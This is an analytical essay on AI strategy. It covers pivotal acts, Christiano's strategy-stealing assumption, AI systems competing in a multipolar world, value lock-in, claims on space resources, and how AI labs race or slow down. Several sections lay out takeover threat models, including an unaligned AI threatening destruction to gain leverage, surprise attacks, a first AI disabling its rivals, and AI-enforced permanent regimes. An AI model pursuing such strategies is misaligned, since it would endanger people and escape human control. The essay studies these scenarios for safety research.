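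Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a broader programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which depends less on who is ahead. *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues that society should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software, vaccines and air filtering, so that they arrive before the technologies that help attackers. This doesn't require anyone to be in charge of the result. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, in case d/acc was not enough. Even this hopeful programme may therefore need someone to slow AI down.

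A head start helps most when defences last. Once developers fix a software flaw and users install the fix, no later attacker can use that flaw, however capable its AI is. Defenders who go first can therefore remove many of the easy targets, and can check new code before releasing it. In biology, by contrast, manufacturers have to make a vaccine for each new pathogen and health workers have to give it to huge numbers of people. Air filters protect against many pathogens at once, but factories still have to build them. Secure computers would not be enough to defend against a much larger robot army.

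The Mythos Preview case supports both sides. As Karnofsky would hope, AI found flaws far faster than people had. But people then had to check and approve the fixes, which is the kind of delay that worries Byrnes. Stenberg's experience shows why maintainers can't trust every report. Defence worked best where one organisation could find a flaw, approve the repair and install it. The case is weaker evidence about Byrnes's main concern, because it involved people with hacking tools and not an AI acting on its own.

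### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky doesn't think gradual defence will be enough. He argues that the first group with a powerful aligned AI must use it for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he used destroying the world's advanced AI chips to illustrate the scale he had in mind, but said it was not what he would do.

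He reasons that other groups will be able to build a dangerous system soon after the first group can, and that less capable groups will follow. He also argues that nobody has found an act powerful enough to stop every other project but modest enough for a weak, obviously safe AI to carry out. The first attempt would therefore need a system capable enough to be very dangerous if its alignment failed.

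Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in a 2022 essay that even planning a pivotal act could do harm. If a company intends to shut down its competitors by force, those competitors have good reason to race it, spy on it or attack it first. In the lead budget, such a plan may shorten A, the time before a rival attacks, by more than it shortens P. Critch would rather a company showed governments and the public what its AI can do, so that legitimate institutions can decide how to stop dangerous projects.

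A group able to destroy every rival's chips could probably also dictate terms to everyone afterwards, so other people would have to trust it not to do so. They would have to trust its AI too, since the plan gives an enormous task to a system that has never done anything like it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, questioned whether any single act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research and convincing demonstrations of risk. Like Karnofsky, he expected aligned systems to take opportunities that an unaligned system could have used to grow.

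Smaller contributions are enough only if they reduce the danger quickly. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 5% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 64% after twenty years. Yudkowsky compares a similar situation to waiting for the ace of clubs. If the annual chance starts at 5% and halves every year, the cumulative chance never reaches 10%.

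## What happens if safe and unsafe systems coexist

If nobody carries out a pivotal act, a careless developer may eventually build an unaligned system in a world that already has aligned ones. They would then compete for the same money, computers and political influence. Christiano and Karnofsky expect aligned systems to take opportunities that an unaligned one could have used, but this protects people only if aligned AI can compete on roughly equal terms.

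Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that, for every way an unaligned AI could gain influence over the long-run future, people with aligned AI and similar resources have a way to gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory argument that, in some board games, the second player can't have a guaranteed win because the first player could "steal" the winning strategy and use it first. An aligned AI doesn't have to spy on a rival to do this. It looks for good investments just as an unaligned one would, but the profits go to its owners.

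### Why a majority should keep its share

Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group competes as well as the unaligned AI, all 100 competitors have the same prospects, so the people can expect to keep 99% of the influence.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a version of this argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Her players divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose the majority can form k groups, each as large as the minority. Each group chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the minority. All k + 1 groups then expect the same share, which can't be more than 1/(k + 1), so the majority expects at least

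k/(k + 1)

If the majority has 99% of the players, k is 99 and the majority expects at least 99%. With 70%, k is 2 and the guarantee is 67%. With 60%, k is 1 and the guarantee is just half, because the players left over after the groups have formed may lose.

A small game shows how this can happen. Five players each choose red or blue. Each player who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the rest split the money equally. Two allies who choose different colours always win money from the other three. If each player starts with a dollar, those three end up with at most $2.50 of the $5, although they are 60% of the players.

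A minority has no useful guarantee of a share of the payoff. Taylor describes a game in which players choose among many options and those who pick the most popular one split the whole payoff. A majority can secretly agree on a random option, which everyone else has to guess. With 100 options and 100 players, a minority of 49 would expect less than 1% of the payoff.

On this view, a head start matters because it helps decide who begins with the majority. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one, and capability is a rough stand-in for resources. The careful developer has 54% of their combined resources if capability doubles every year, and 89% if it doubles every month. Taylor's formula guarantees the careful developer only half of the total in the first case, but 89% in the second.

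The argument requires a fixed total, equally skilled systems, and kinds of influence that are useful for any goal. Taylor adds that the majority has to know its rivals' strategies. It may also be unclear what copying those strategies means, because the best way to gain resources depends on a group's location and what it already has. But the majority doesn't need better coordination than the minority, since each of its groups can act independently.

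### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

| What could give other values an advantage | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| Developers can build smart AI but can't align it | This is the most important failure |
| Values change from one generation to the next | He worries much less about this, partly because later generations may be wiser |
| Institutions pursue their own aims, such as short-term targets | This is a real problem, but institutions are weaker than people for now |
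| People are easier to kill than machines | In an extreme case, people could go into cold storage until it was safe |
| A rival manipulates the people whom an aligned AI serves | They could avoid uncontrolled contact, but may refuse to |
| Some values are easier to spread by persuasion | This matters more than the previous two, because it starts before AI is powerful |
| A minority threatens to destroy everything | He has no firm view, but it could be serious |
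| Reckless systems take risks that careful ones won't | Deliberate attempts to kill everyone are probably a greater danger than accidents |
| AI systems with simple goals cooperate more easily | People have adequate ways to cooperate |
| Civilisations influence the world through computer simulations | He sees no obvious reason for copying to fail here |
| People spend on the present as well as the future | This is a one-time loss, and a majority could tax savers to recover some of it |

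He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. Some readers have concluded the opposite from the same list.

The assumption of a fixed total fails if one side can threaten to destroy everything. Christiano imagines a minority that has 1% of the influence and threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it has 99 times as much to lose. If the majority refuses and the chance of destruction is then p, it expects to keep 99% × (1 − p) of the influence, so giving in looks better if p is above about 50%. The majority may not believe the threat, because the minority would also lose its own 1%. But an AI would be more convincing if it cared little about surviving or could commit itself in advance to carrying out the threat.

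Secrecy helps the smaller side more. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources knows who its opponents are, but they may not know it exists. If the unaligned AI could kill most people in a single surprise attack, aligned AI would have no equivalent strategy, because it couldn't attack an enemy it hadn't found, and copying the attack afterwards would be useless.

People also need food, clean air and medicine. An unaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin farmland, and neither would harm it directly. The majority with aligned AI would also have some leverage, because they may control most of the factories and power stations that supply the chips and electricity an unaligned AI needs.

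A difference in skill matters less when the majority is large. Suppose the alignment tax makes aligned systems only 80% as effective with the same resources. A 99% majority would then compete as if it had 98.8%, but a 55% majority would compete as if it had slightly less than half.

An unaligned AI that wants paperclips can begin planning for them at once, but people don't yet know exactly what they want from the distant future. Christiano answers that an aligned AI can gather money, knowledge and security now and ask people later how to use them. This relies on the premise that influence can serve any goal.

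This still leaves people to judge which resources are worth gathering. Suppose an amateur chess player has a superhuman program as an adviser but insists on choosing each short-term goal. They will probably lose to an equally good program that just plays to win. The amateur could hand every decision to the adviser, but would then be less able to notice and correct its mistakes. Christiano replies that if people expect a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, an aligned AI will understand this and gather the same kinds of resources. That works only if people let the AI act on strategies they can't fully understand.

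### Values that care only about growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a July 2025 talk whether good values could compete even if everyone had solved alignment. He expects biological humans to be far too inefficient to compete as workers, but AI could do all the work and still serve human values, just as parents who aren't good fighters can hire a guard to protect their children.

Carlsmith distinguishes competition that is wasteful for both sides from competition in which some values are inherently at a disadvantage. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so an agreement could make both better off. An agreement is much less useful against an AI with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which treat growth and consuming resources as ends in themselves. Even an AI that wants paperclips gives up some growth when it turns metal into paperclips,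 but a locust-like AI has no other goal to divert resources from growth.

A small difference in growth rates compounds. Suppose people with aligned AI own 99% of an economy and a locust-like AI owns 1%. The AI reinvests everything, and its wealth grows by 30% a year. If people spend some of their income on other things and their wealth grows by 27% a year, the AI overtakes them after about 200 years. If their wealth grows by 15% a year, the AI overtakes them in less than 40 years.

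Christiano claims that spending on the present is a one-time loss. This is correct if people set aside a fund for the future and let it grow as fast as the AI's wealth. But if they keep spending part of the fund's income, their share keeps shrinking.

Good values could have other disadvantages. People who hold them may refuse to lie, steal or use a strategy that causes great suffering. They may stop to think about whether a plan is right, while a less careful rival goes ahead. Carlsmith points out that liberal democracies have done well for only about a century, which is weak evidence that their values will always be competitive.

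His remedy is to constrain competition. Governments could forbid anyone to create AI with locust-like values, or could limit population growth, new technology, military forces and the settlement of space. But it would be hard to know where to draw the line. Ordinary systems might gradually come to value power for its own sake, and those that did would tend to gain power over the rest.

An authority strong enough to prevent this could become a dictatorship. Even one with good intentions might protect established groups from newcomers and stop people from experimenting or learning. Carlsmith compares such control to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over locust-like values.

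In answer to a question, Carlsmith accepted that his example is "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick the worst rival from all possible sets of values. Real competition may never produce that rival. A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and puts the expected loss from leaving locust-like systems alone at about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith also suggests that a future full of such systems might not be worthless, since they would have to be intelligent and might be conscious.

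Another questioner suggested that competition could favour good values, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If locust-like systems owned most of the money, efficient markets would mainly supply things that helped those systems grow.

### Whether several systems would survive

A majority of aligned systems can protect people only if more than one powerful system survives. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a case in which the first powerful AI tries to disable all the others as soon as it can. It succeeds if

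attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. If the lag is 15 days, the second AI's defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the lag is 60 days, the first AI attacks a month before the second can start preparing.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than either defences or the lag, which would leave a single winner. They would prefer several systems to survive, and in their model a shorter lag makes this more likely. This conflicts with the case for giving a careful developer a long lead. A long lead protects people if the leader's system is aligned, but it gives a misaligned system more time to eliminate every competitor.

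Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a large population of AIs to a single winner. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single winner would then have only that 10% chance, whereas a large population would almost certainly include some aligned systems. These could speak for people and form alliances, as small countries do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people might still die as bystanders if the systems kept fighting.

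Even if some systems are aligned, most may not be. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is, but only about a one in 7,000 chance that at least six are. Taylor's guarantee doesn't protect an aligned minority, so people would have to rely on bargaining.

The systems' chances of being aligned may not be independent. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that whether the first advanced AI is aligned will probably determine, or at least be a good guide to, whether later ones are. Developers might copy the same model or use the same training methods. If all ten systems in the example share one outcome, the chance of an aligned majority rises to 10%, but the chance of at least one aligned system falls from 65% to 10%.

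If AI systems were nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned, there would rarely be aligned systems available to stop misaligned ones. Open-weight models are a reason to doubt that every system would turn out alike. People have already removed safeguards from models they downloaded, and somebody could retrain an aligned system to pursue a harmful goal.

### Whether unaligned rivals would restrain one another

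People might survive even without a majority of aligned systems if the unaligned ones had reasons to treat them well. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) assumes that a superintelligence doesn't care about people, wants resources and is much stronger than any government. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that takes too much from them will lose the future income it would have gotten from them. Competition for people would then limit how much each AI took.

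If people can't leave, a patient AI may still let them keep enough to go on producing. Suppose they make goods worth 100 a year. An AI that seizes everything gets 100 once and then nothing, while one that takes 40 can do so every year. Taking 40 is better for an AI that values next year's income at more than 60% of this year's. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is shortsighted.

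This reasoning depends on people producing something that the AI can't produce more efficiently with its own machines. If Carlsmith is right about human labour, a patient AI might gain more by taking people's land and energy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI to an invasive species because developers design it to do the things people do. It also notes that when one human group has been much stronger than another, the weaker group has generally fared badly.

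Competition may work better for advice than for control. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each built by a different drug company. Each system's goals are for the patient to recover and for the doctor to prescribe its maker's drug. Whichever drug she chooses, exactly one company benefits, so the commercial biases cancel out when the systems' goals are averaged, leaving only the patient's recovery.

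Collina and colleagues prove that if a user's goals are a weighted mix of the AI systems' goals, competition between the systems can make their advice as useful as advice from a perfectly aligned system. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best decision. They also tested whether a mix can come closer to someone's values than any of its parts. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then had it judge them again under up to 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best mix of the resulting judgements matched the original judgements much better than any single version did.

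However, the doctor makes the final decision, and no adviser can overrule her. The result also fails if every system has the same bias. If all of them want control of more computers and people don't want them to have it, every mix of their goals will still include wanting that control. So a market with many AI systems offers little protection if they are all misaligned in the same way.

### When an aligned majority can protect people

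Christiano's strongest reply to many of the failures on his list is that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Governments could use aligned systems to find an unaligned AI, cut off its money and shut down its computers. A 99% majority would have far more resources than it needed for this, but it would have to find the minority and agree to act before the minority could do irreversible harm.

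The majority also has to remain aligned while its members deal with other systems. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, one agent saw which of two opinions each of the others supported and then chose one itself. Its chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

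P = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m measures the current majority, from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's bias toward one opinion regardless of the majority.

If β is high enough, a group can stay stuck on one opinion even though its members would more often choose the other one if the group were evenly split. According to the formula, when β is 2, this can happen even if each agent would choose the other opinion up to 74% of the time in an even split. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the roughly 100 pairs of opinions were in the range where a group could get stuck.

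De Marzo and colleagues then temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. In a group of Gemma agents choosing between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, adding 35 stubborn agents, only 41% of the enlarged group, changed the majority opinion, and the change lasted after the researchers removed them. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the agents returned to their original opinion even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents.

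"Aligned" in this experiment means only that an agent follows the model's usual preference. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind haven't shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents also had no memory and saw one another's opinions without reasons. An AI that reliably tried to protect people might not abandon that goal just because others disagreed. The experiment is still a good reason to test AI systems in groups, because testing one agent alone wouldn't show that a determined minority could change the group's behaviour.

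People could find it harder to act together than unaligned AI systems would. Aligned systems serve companies and governments that compete with one another, while unaligned systems with simple goals might agree more easily on how to divide the gains. If 99 groups each wait for another to pay for monitoring, their combined resources won't help them find a hidden system.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that a world with many AI systems might face an existential threat even if developers solve alignment, because nobody knows whether defence will be easier than attack. If one successful attack can kill everyone, safe systems would have to stop every attempt, so keeping even a very large majority on average wouldn't be enough. A smaller majority might protect people better if it could prevent most attempts from being made.

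## Whether an early advantage would last

Aligned systems protect people only while they remain the majority and keep their goals, and a head start doesn't guarantee that they will do either. A lead in capability disappears once everyone reaches the same technical limit, so a lead of months can affect the following centuries only if the leader uses it to do something that others can't later undo.

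The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such steps will probably become possible this century. He expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage for one country or alliance, which would then try to protect its position.

MacAskill is answering people who think the effects of almost anything we do now will "wash out" in the long run, with human extinction as the exception. Some of them also want to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the distant future. He points out that these views conflict, because AI systems that displaced people would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who expects that civilisation to be worse than ours already accepts that an early contest can affect the value of the far future.

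He borrows a definition of "lock-in" from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply, though the feature can keep changing. For example, if either America or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might later change beyond recognition, but the kind of future people got could still depend on which country had won.

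### Goals that do not age

Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that reliably did what they wanted, but AI might remove all three limits.

MacAskill describes how a dominant country could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The country would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would build military and police robots that obeyed the constitution and watched for anyone making robots that didn't. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, and sometimes load an original copy to check that the working systems hadn't drifted. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

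Keeping several copies of a goal can make it last a very long time. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any century. A single copy would last about 10,000 years on average. If there were five copies, and the majority repaired any copy that disagreed, the goal would be lost only if at least three failed in the same century. The chance of that in any given century is about one in 100,000, so the goal would last about ten million years on average.

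That figure assumes the copies fail independently. If the developers gave the AGI a subtly wrong goal, all five copies would have it, and the machinery that prevents drift would also prevent people from correcting the mistake.

A ruler could also stay in power personally. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might be less stable than it sounds, because if Stalin wanted to be in charge himself, each copy would want to be in charge too, and only one could be. An AGI whose goal is to enforce a text doesn't have this problem.

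Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and people will choose what those systems want. A dictator could create a population that sincerely supported the regime, with no need for surveillance. A free society's moral views could also become fixed if each generation designed the next to share them. People may also become able to edit their own beliefs. MacAskill worries that a religious zealot might choose to become permanently certain of their faith, or that social pressure might push ordinary people to make their own beliefs permanent.

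### Whether history would settle down

Almost nothing in politics has stayed fixed so far, which is a good reason to doubt that anything will. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet it always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but not that history will also settle into a fixed state. His case for that has to depend on the particular technologies.

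A regime might work towards permanence in stages, making itself secure for ten years, using that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving 20 stages, or about ten million years. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. But a regime with a constant 1% chance of collapse per century would almost certainly be gone within 100,000 years. The argument therefore depends on the regime using each period of security to secure a longer one, without the risk of failure rising from one stage to the next.

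MacAskill's historical examples are better evidence that rulers will try this than that they will succeed. Pope Innocent III's crusade began the destruction of Catharism, a Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Hitler ruled for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge for less than four. Foreign armies removed both, a threat that a world government would not face.

In MacAskill's personal judgement, events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover. That would still leave about two-thirds of the variance at the end of the century.

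### Claims on the sun and the stars

A leader could also keep its advantage by controlling something that others need and can't replace. This might be sunlight in space or advanced chips on Earth, though rivals could eventually build their own chip factories.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilisation could collect nearly all the sun's energy. Automated machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, use the power to mine the planet, and turn the material into mirrors orbiting the sun. The new mirrors would power more mining. If each batch of material takes five years to turn into working collectors, the machines would use up the planet in about 31 years, with most of the mass used in the last four.

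On those figures, the collecting area doubles about every seven months on average. If two groups mined Mercury side by side at that rate and one started seven months earlier, that group would have about two-thirds of the mirrors when the planet ran out. Neither could repeat the process there, so the early start would give the first group a lasting larger share of the sun's output, unless somebody redistributed it or attacked during those 31 years.

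The energy could then be used to launch self-copying probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe carries a rocket to slow down and lands a machine weighing only 30 grams. The universe's expansion limits how far a probe can ever get.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Furthest reach, in light-years | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
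| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Distances are measured as they are today. The calculations use only known physics, but nobody can build most of the equipment. With a 500-tonne landing machine, the launches would need about 750 to 11,400 years of the sun's energy output. If intergalactic space contained ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have trouble getting beyond our small group of galaxies.

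Paul Christiano has argued that a delay of a few decades is negligible on astronomical timescales. MacAskill worries that whoever reaches star systems first may keep them indefinitely, because they could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If the rule were "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold essentially all resources from then on.

A simple calculation, which neither of them makes, answers part of this question. If two civilisations send probes in every direction from the same place at 99% of the speed of light, but one starts ten years later, the later one never reaches anything first and so gets nothing if claims are exclusive.

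If two civilisations have agreed to split the galaxies equally, the second to leave still gets almost exactly half. Leaving ten years late shortens its reach of 13.3 billion light-years by at most ten light-years. That removes about two billionths of the volume it can reach, or fewer than ten of the 4.13 billion galaxies. A delay of a million years would shrink that volume by only about 0.02%.

Christiano is therefore right about how much a delay would lose, and MacAskill is right that latecomers could still lose everything. The value of a lead depends far more on the rule for claims than on the lead's size. If the rule gives everything to whoever claims it first, a lead of one day is worth as much as a lead of a million years. Neither is worth much if the rule is an equal split.

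Being first also matters less if a later civilisation is faster. If the first leaves at 80% of light speed and the second follows ten years later at 99%, the second overtakes the first 42 years after setting out, while both are still well inside our galaxy. A leader that rushed to launch slower probes could lose nearly everything to a rival that waited for better ones.

The rule depends partly on force, because the second civilisation's 30-gram machine would arrive where the first had already been building for years and would struggle to take anything. Armstrong and Sandberg think this could start a rush. A civilisation that was happy to leave the universe empty might still fear that another would claim it. Claiming it first would take few resources, so the civilisation would have no reason to wait.

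A leader might also stop its rivals from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, considers whether somebody could do this by filling nearby orbits with debris. If a rocket would hit seven pieces on average and any hit would destroy it, only about one launch in 1,100 would succeed. If shielding made nine hits out of ten harmless, about half would. *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Forethought's summary of the research, says the shielding's extra weight would be large but manageable. *Could space debris block access to outer space*, the version on the forum LessWrong, says deliberate debris turned out to be "much less of a big deal" than it first seemed, but that better ways to block launches might exist.

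Agreeing to share space is harder once somebody is ahead. A leader that could take every galaxy would give up half of them by sharing, so it needs a reason to share, such as a binding promise or fear of being attacked before it launches its probes. Sharing is much more attractive before anyone knows who will lead, because two equal rivals are then choosing between a certain half and an even chance of everything or nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for early work on the law of property in space, and argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries to claim sovereignty in space, but it provides no way to stop a probe.

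An auction wouldn't solve the problem, because the richest bidders would win. People who spend their money on the present would have less to bid than an AI that cares only about the distant future. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage of this kind could make us lose much of the universe's potential value. His objection would hold if the AI had the advantage on the day of the auction.

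### What could still wear an advantage away

Advanced AI seems best suited to preventing drift in goals. Robin Hanson has argued that a civilisation spreading from star to star would evolve towards expanding as fast as possible, because the fastest-expanding colonies would found the most new ones. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, so there may be only two steps between the original civilisation and its furthest colony. If goals have a 1% chance of changing at each step, they have a 98% chance of staying the same over two steps but almost no chance over a thousand. This applies only if the probes stop spreading once they have settled, because systems that kept competing within each galaxy would give selection more time to work.

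Obedient robots could also make rebellion harder, but they would do less to prevent quarrels among the people who command them, particularly if each person controlled some of the robots. Dissidents could flee into space so fast that nobody could catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that to prevent this, a government would have to send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe first.

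New technology has often overturned established powers. MacAskill expects such upheaval to stop when there is nothing important left to invent, but AI would first make it much worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A leader a few months ahead would have to keep its position through the most unstable period before benefiting from the calm afterwards.

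Weaker countries can combine against a stronger one, and AI may not prevent this. If a leader has 40% of the world's resources and three rivals have 20% each, the rivals together are one and a half times as strong as the leader. Such alliances often fail because the members don't trust one another. MacAskill suggests that countries could build their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and let each other inspect the systems to check that they do. A leader could use this method to bind the countries it dominates, but its rivals could also use it to hold together an alliance against it. The rivals would need to agree on the treaty before the leader became stronger than all of them combined.

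## Whether to race, pace or stop

Developers and governments have to decide how fast to develop AI before they know how long a lead would last or how much safety work a powerful system would need. A careful developer might try to get ahead, use a lead to slow down, agree with rivals to slow down together, or support a ban on building superintelligence. People often defend more than one of these policies. Anthropic, for example, competes to lead while asking governments to slow everyone down.

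### Why a careful developer might want to lead

The case for leading starts from the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not careful developers take part. If they stay out, a less careful developer gets there first, whereas leading gives them some time to work on safety and lets them study the most capable models before anyone else. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so the company had to be at the cutting edge. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

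Dario Amodei founded Anthropic on a related idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and it attracts staff by being known for responsible practices. When somebody takes a job there because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

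He insists that this doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also admits that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei still cares which country builds AI first, and he writes in the same essay that it must not be an authoritarian state. The distinction between companies and countries makes some sense, because Anthropic's reputation with American engineers and customers probably puts little pressure on a Chinese laboratory. But it also means his strategy for making other companies safer doesn't address his worry about China.

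In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so getting competitors to match them does little to make up for speeding those competitors up. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the example has less effect than one set by the leader.

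Suppose a careful company enters the race and gains a three-month lead over a careless rival, but brings powerful AI a year closer. Safety researchers lose twelve months of earlier work and gain three months at the end. If AI makes their work ten times faster in those last months, they gain the equivalent of thirty months and come out ahead. If AI only doubles their speed, they gain the equivalent of six months, which is less than the twelve they lost. The case for leading therefore depends on late safety work being much more productive than early work, and on the leader using its lead for safety.

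### What companies have promised to do about rivals

In its charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Keeping such a promise could greatly lengthen a careful leader's head start. Suppose the leader is six weeks ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI joins it, the leader's head start grows to six months, which gives it more than four times as long to work on safety and protection. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was value-aligned and how close it was to success. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI were level in late November 2026.

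In April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles*, that left out its charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. This goes slightly too far, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise in it. In the new statement, OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That could lead to a broader pause than the charter's promise would, but OpenAI doesn't say what would trigger one.

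The companies' safety frameworks set out the precautions a model needs at each level of danger, but some have allowed those precautions to depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

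Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company level with a rival could reasonably decide that this promise doesn't apply to it.

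The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once a rival has released a system that poses the same danger. But each company judges its rivals' safety, so one careless release could lead several others to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the rival limits how far it can relax its own, but staying safer than a very careless rival would require little.

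### Slowing down within a lead

A leader can slow down without anyone's permission. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls this "burning lead" and finds it more attractive than most other kinds of pause. It needs no regulator, and it can't turn into a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear enough, the competitor might agree to stop too. But today's leads are too short for a long pause like this.

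Anthropic has tried slowing down on a small scale. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

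However, Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company can therefore lose a lot of business through a delay that gives the rest of the world almost no extra time. Better protection against theft may still justify that loss.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom also asks how long we should wait to build superintelligence if we could choose the date. His model maximises the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. He leaves out future generations and more exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

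The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching is then better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

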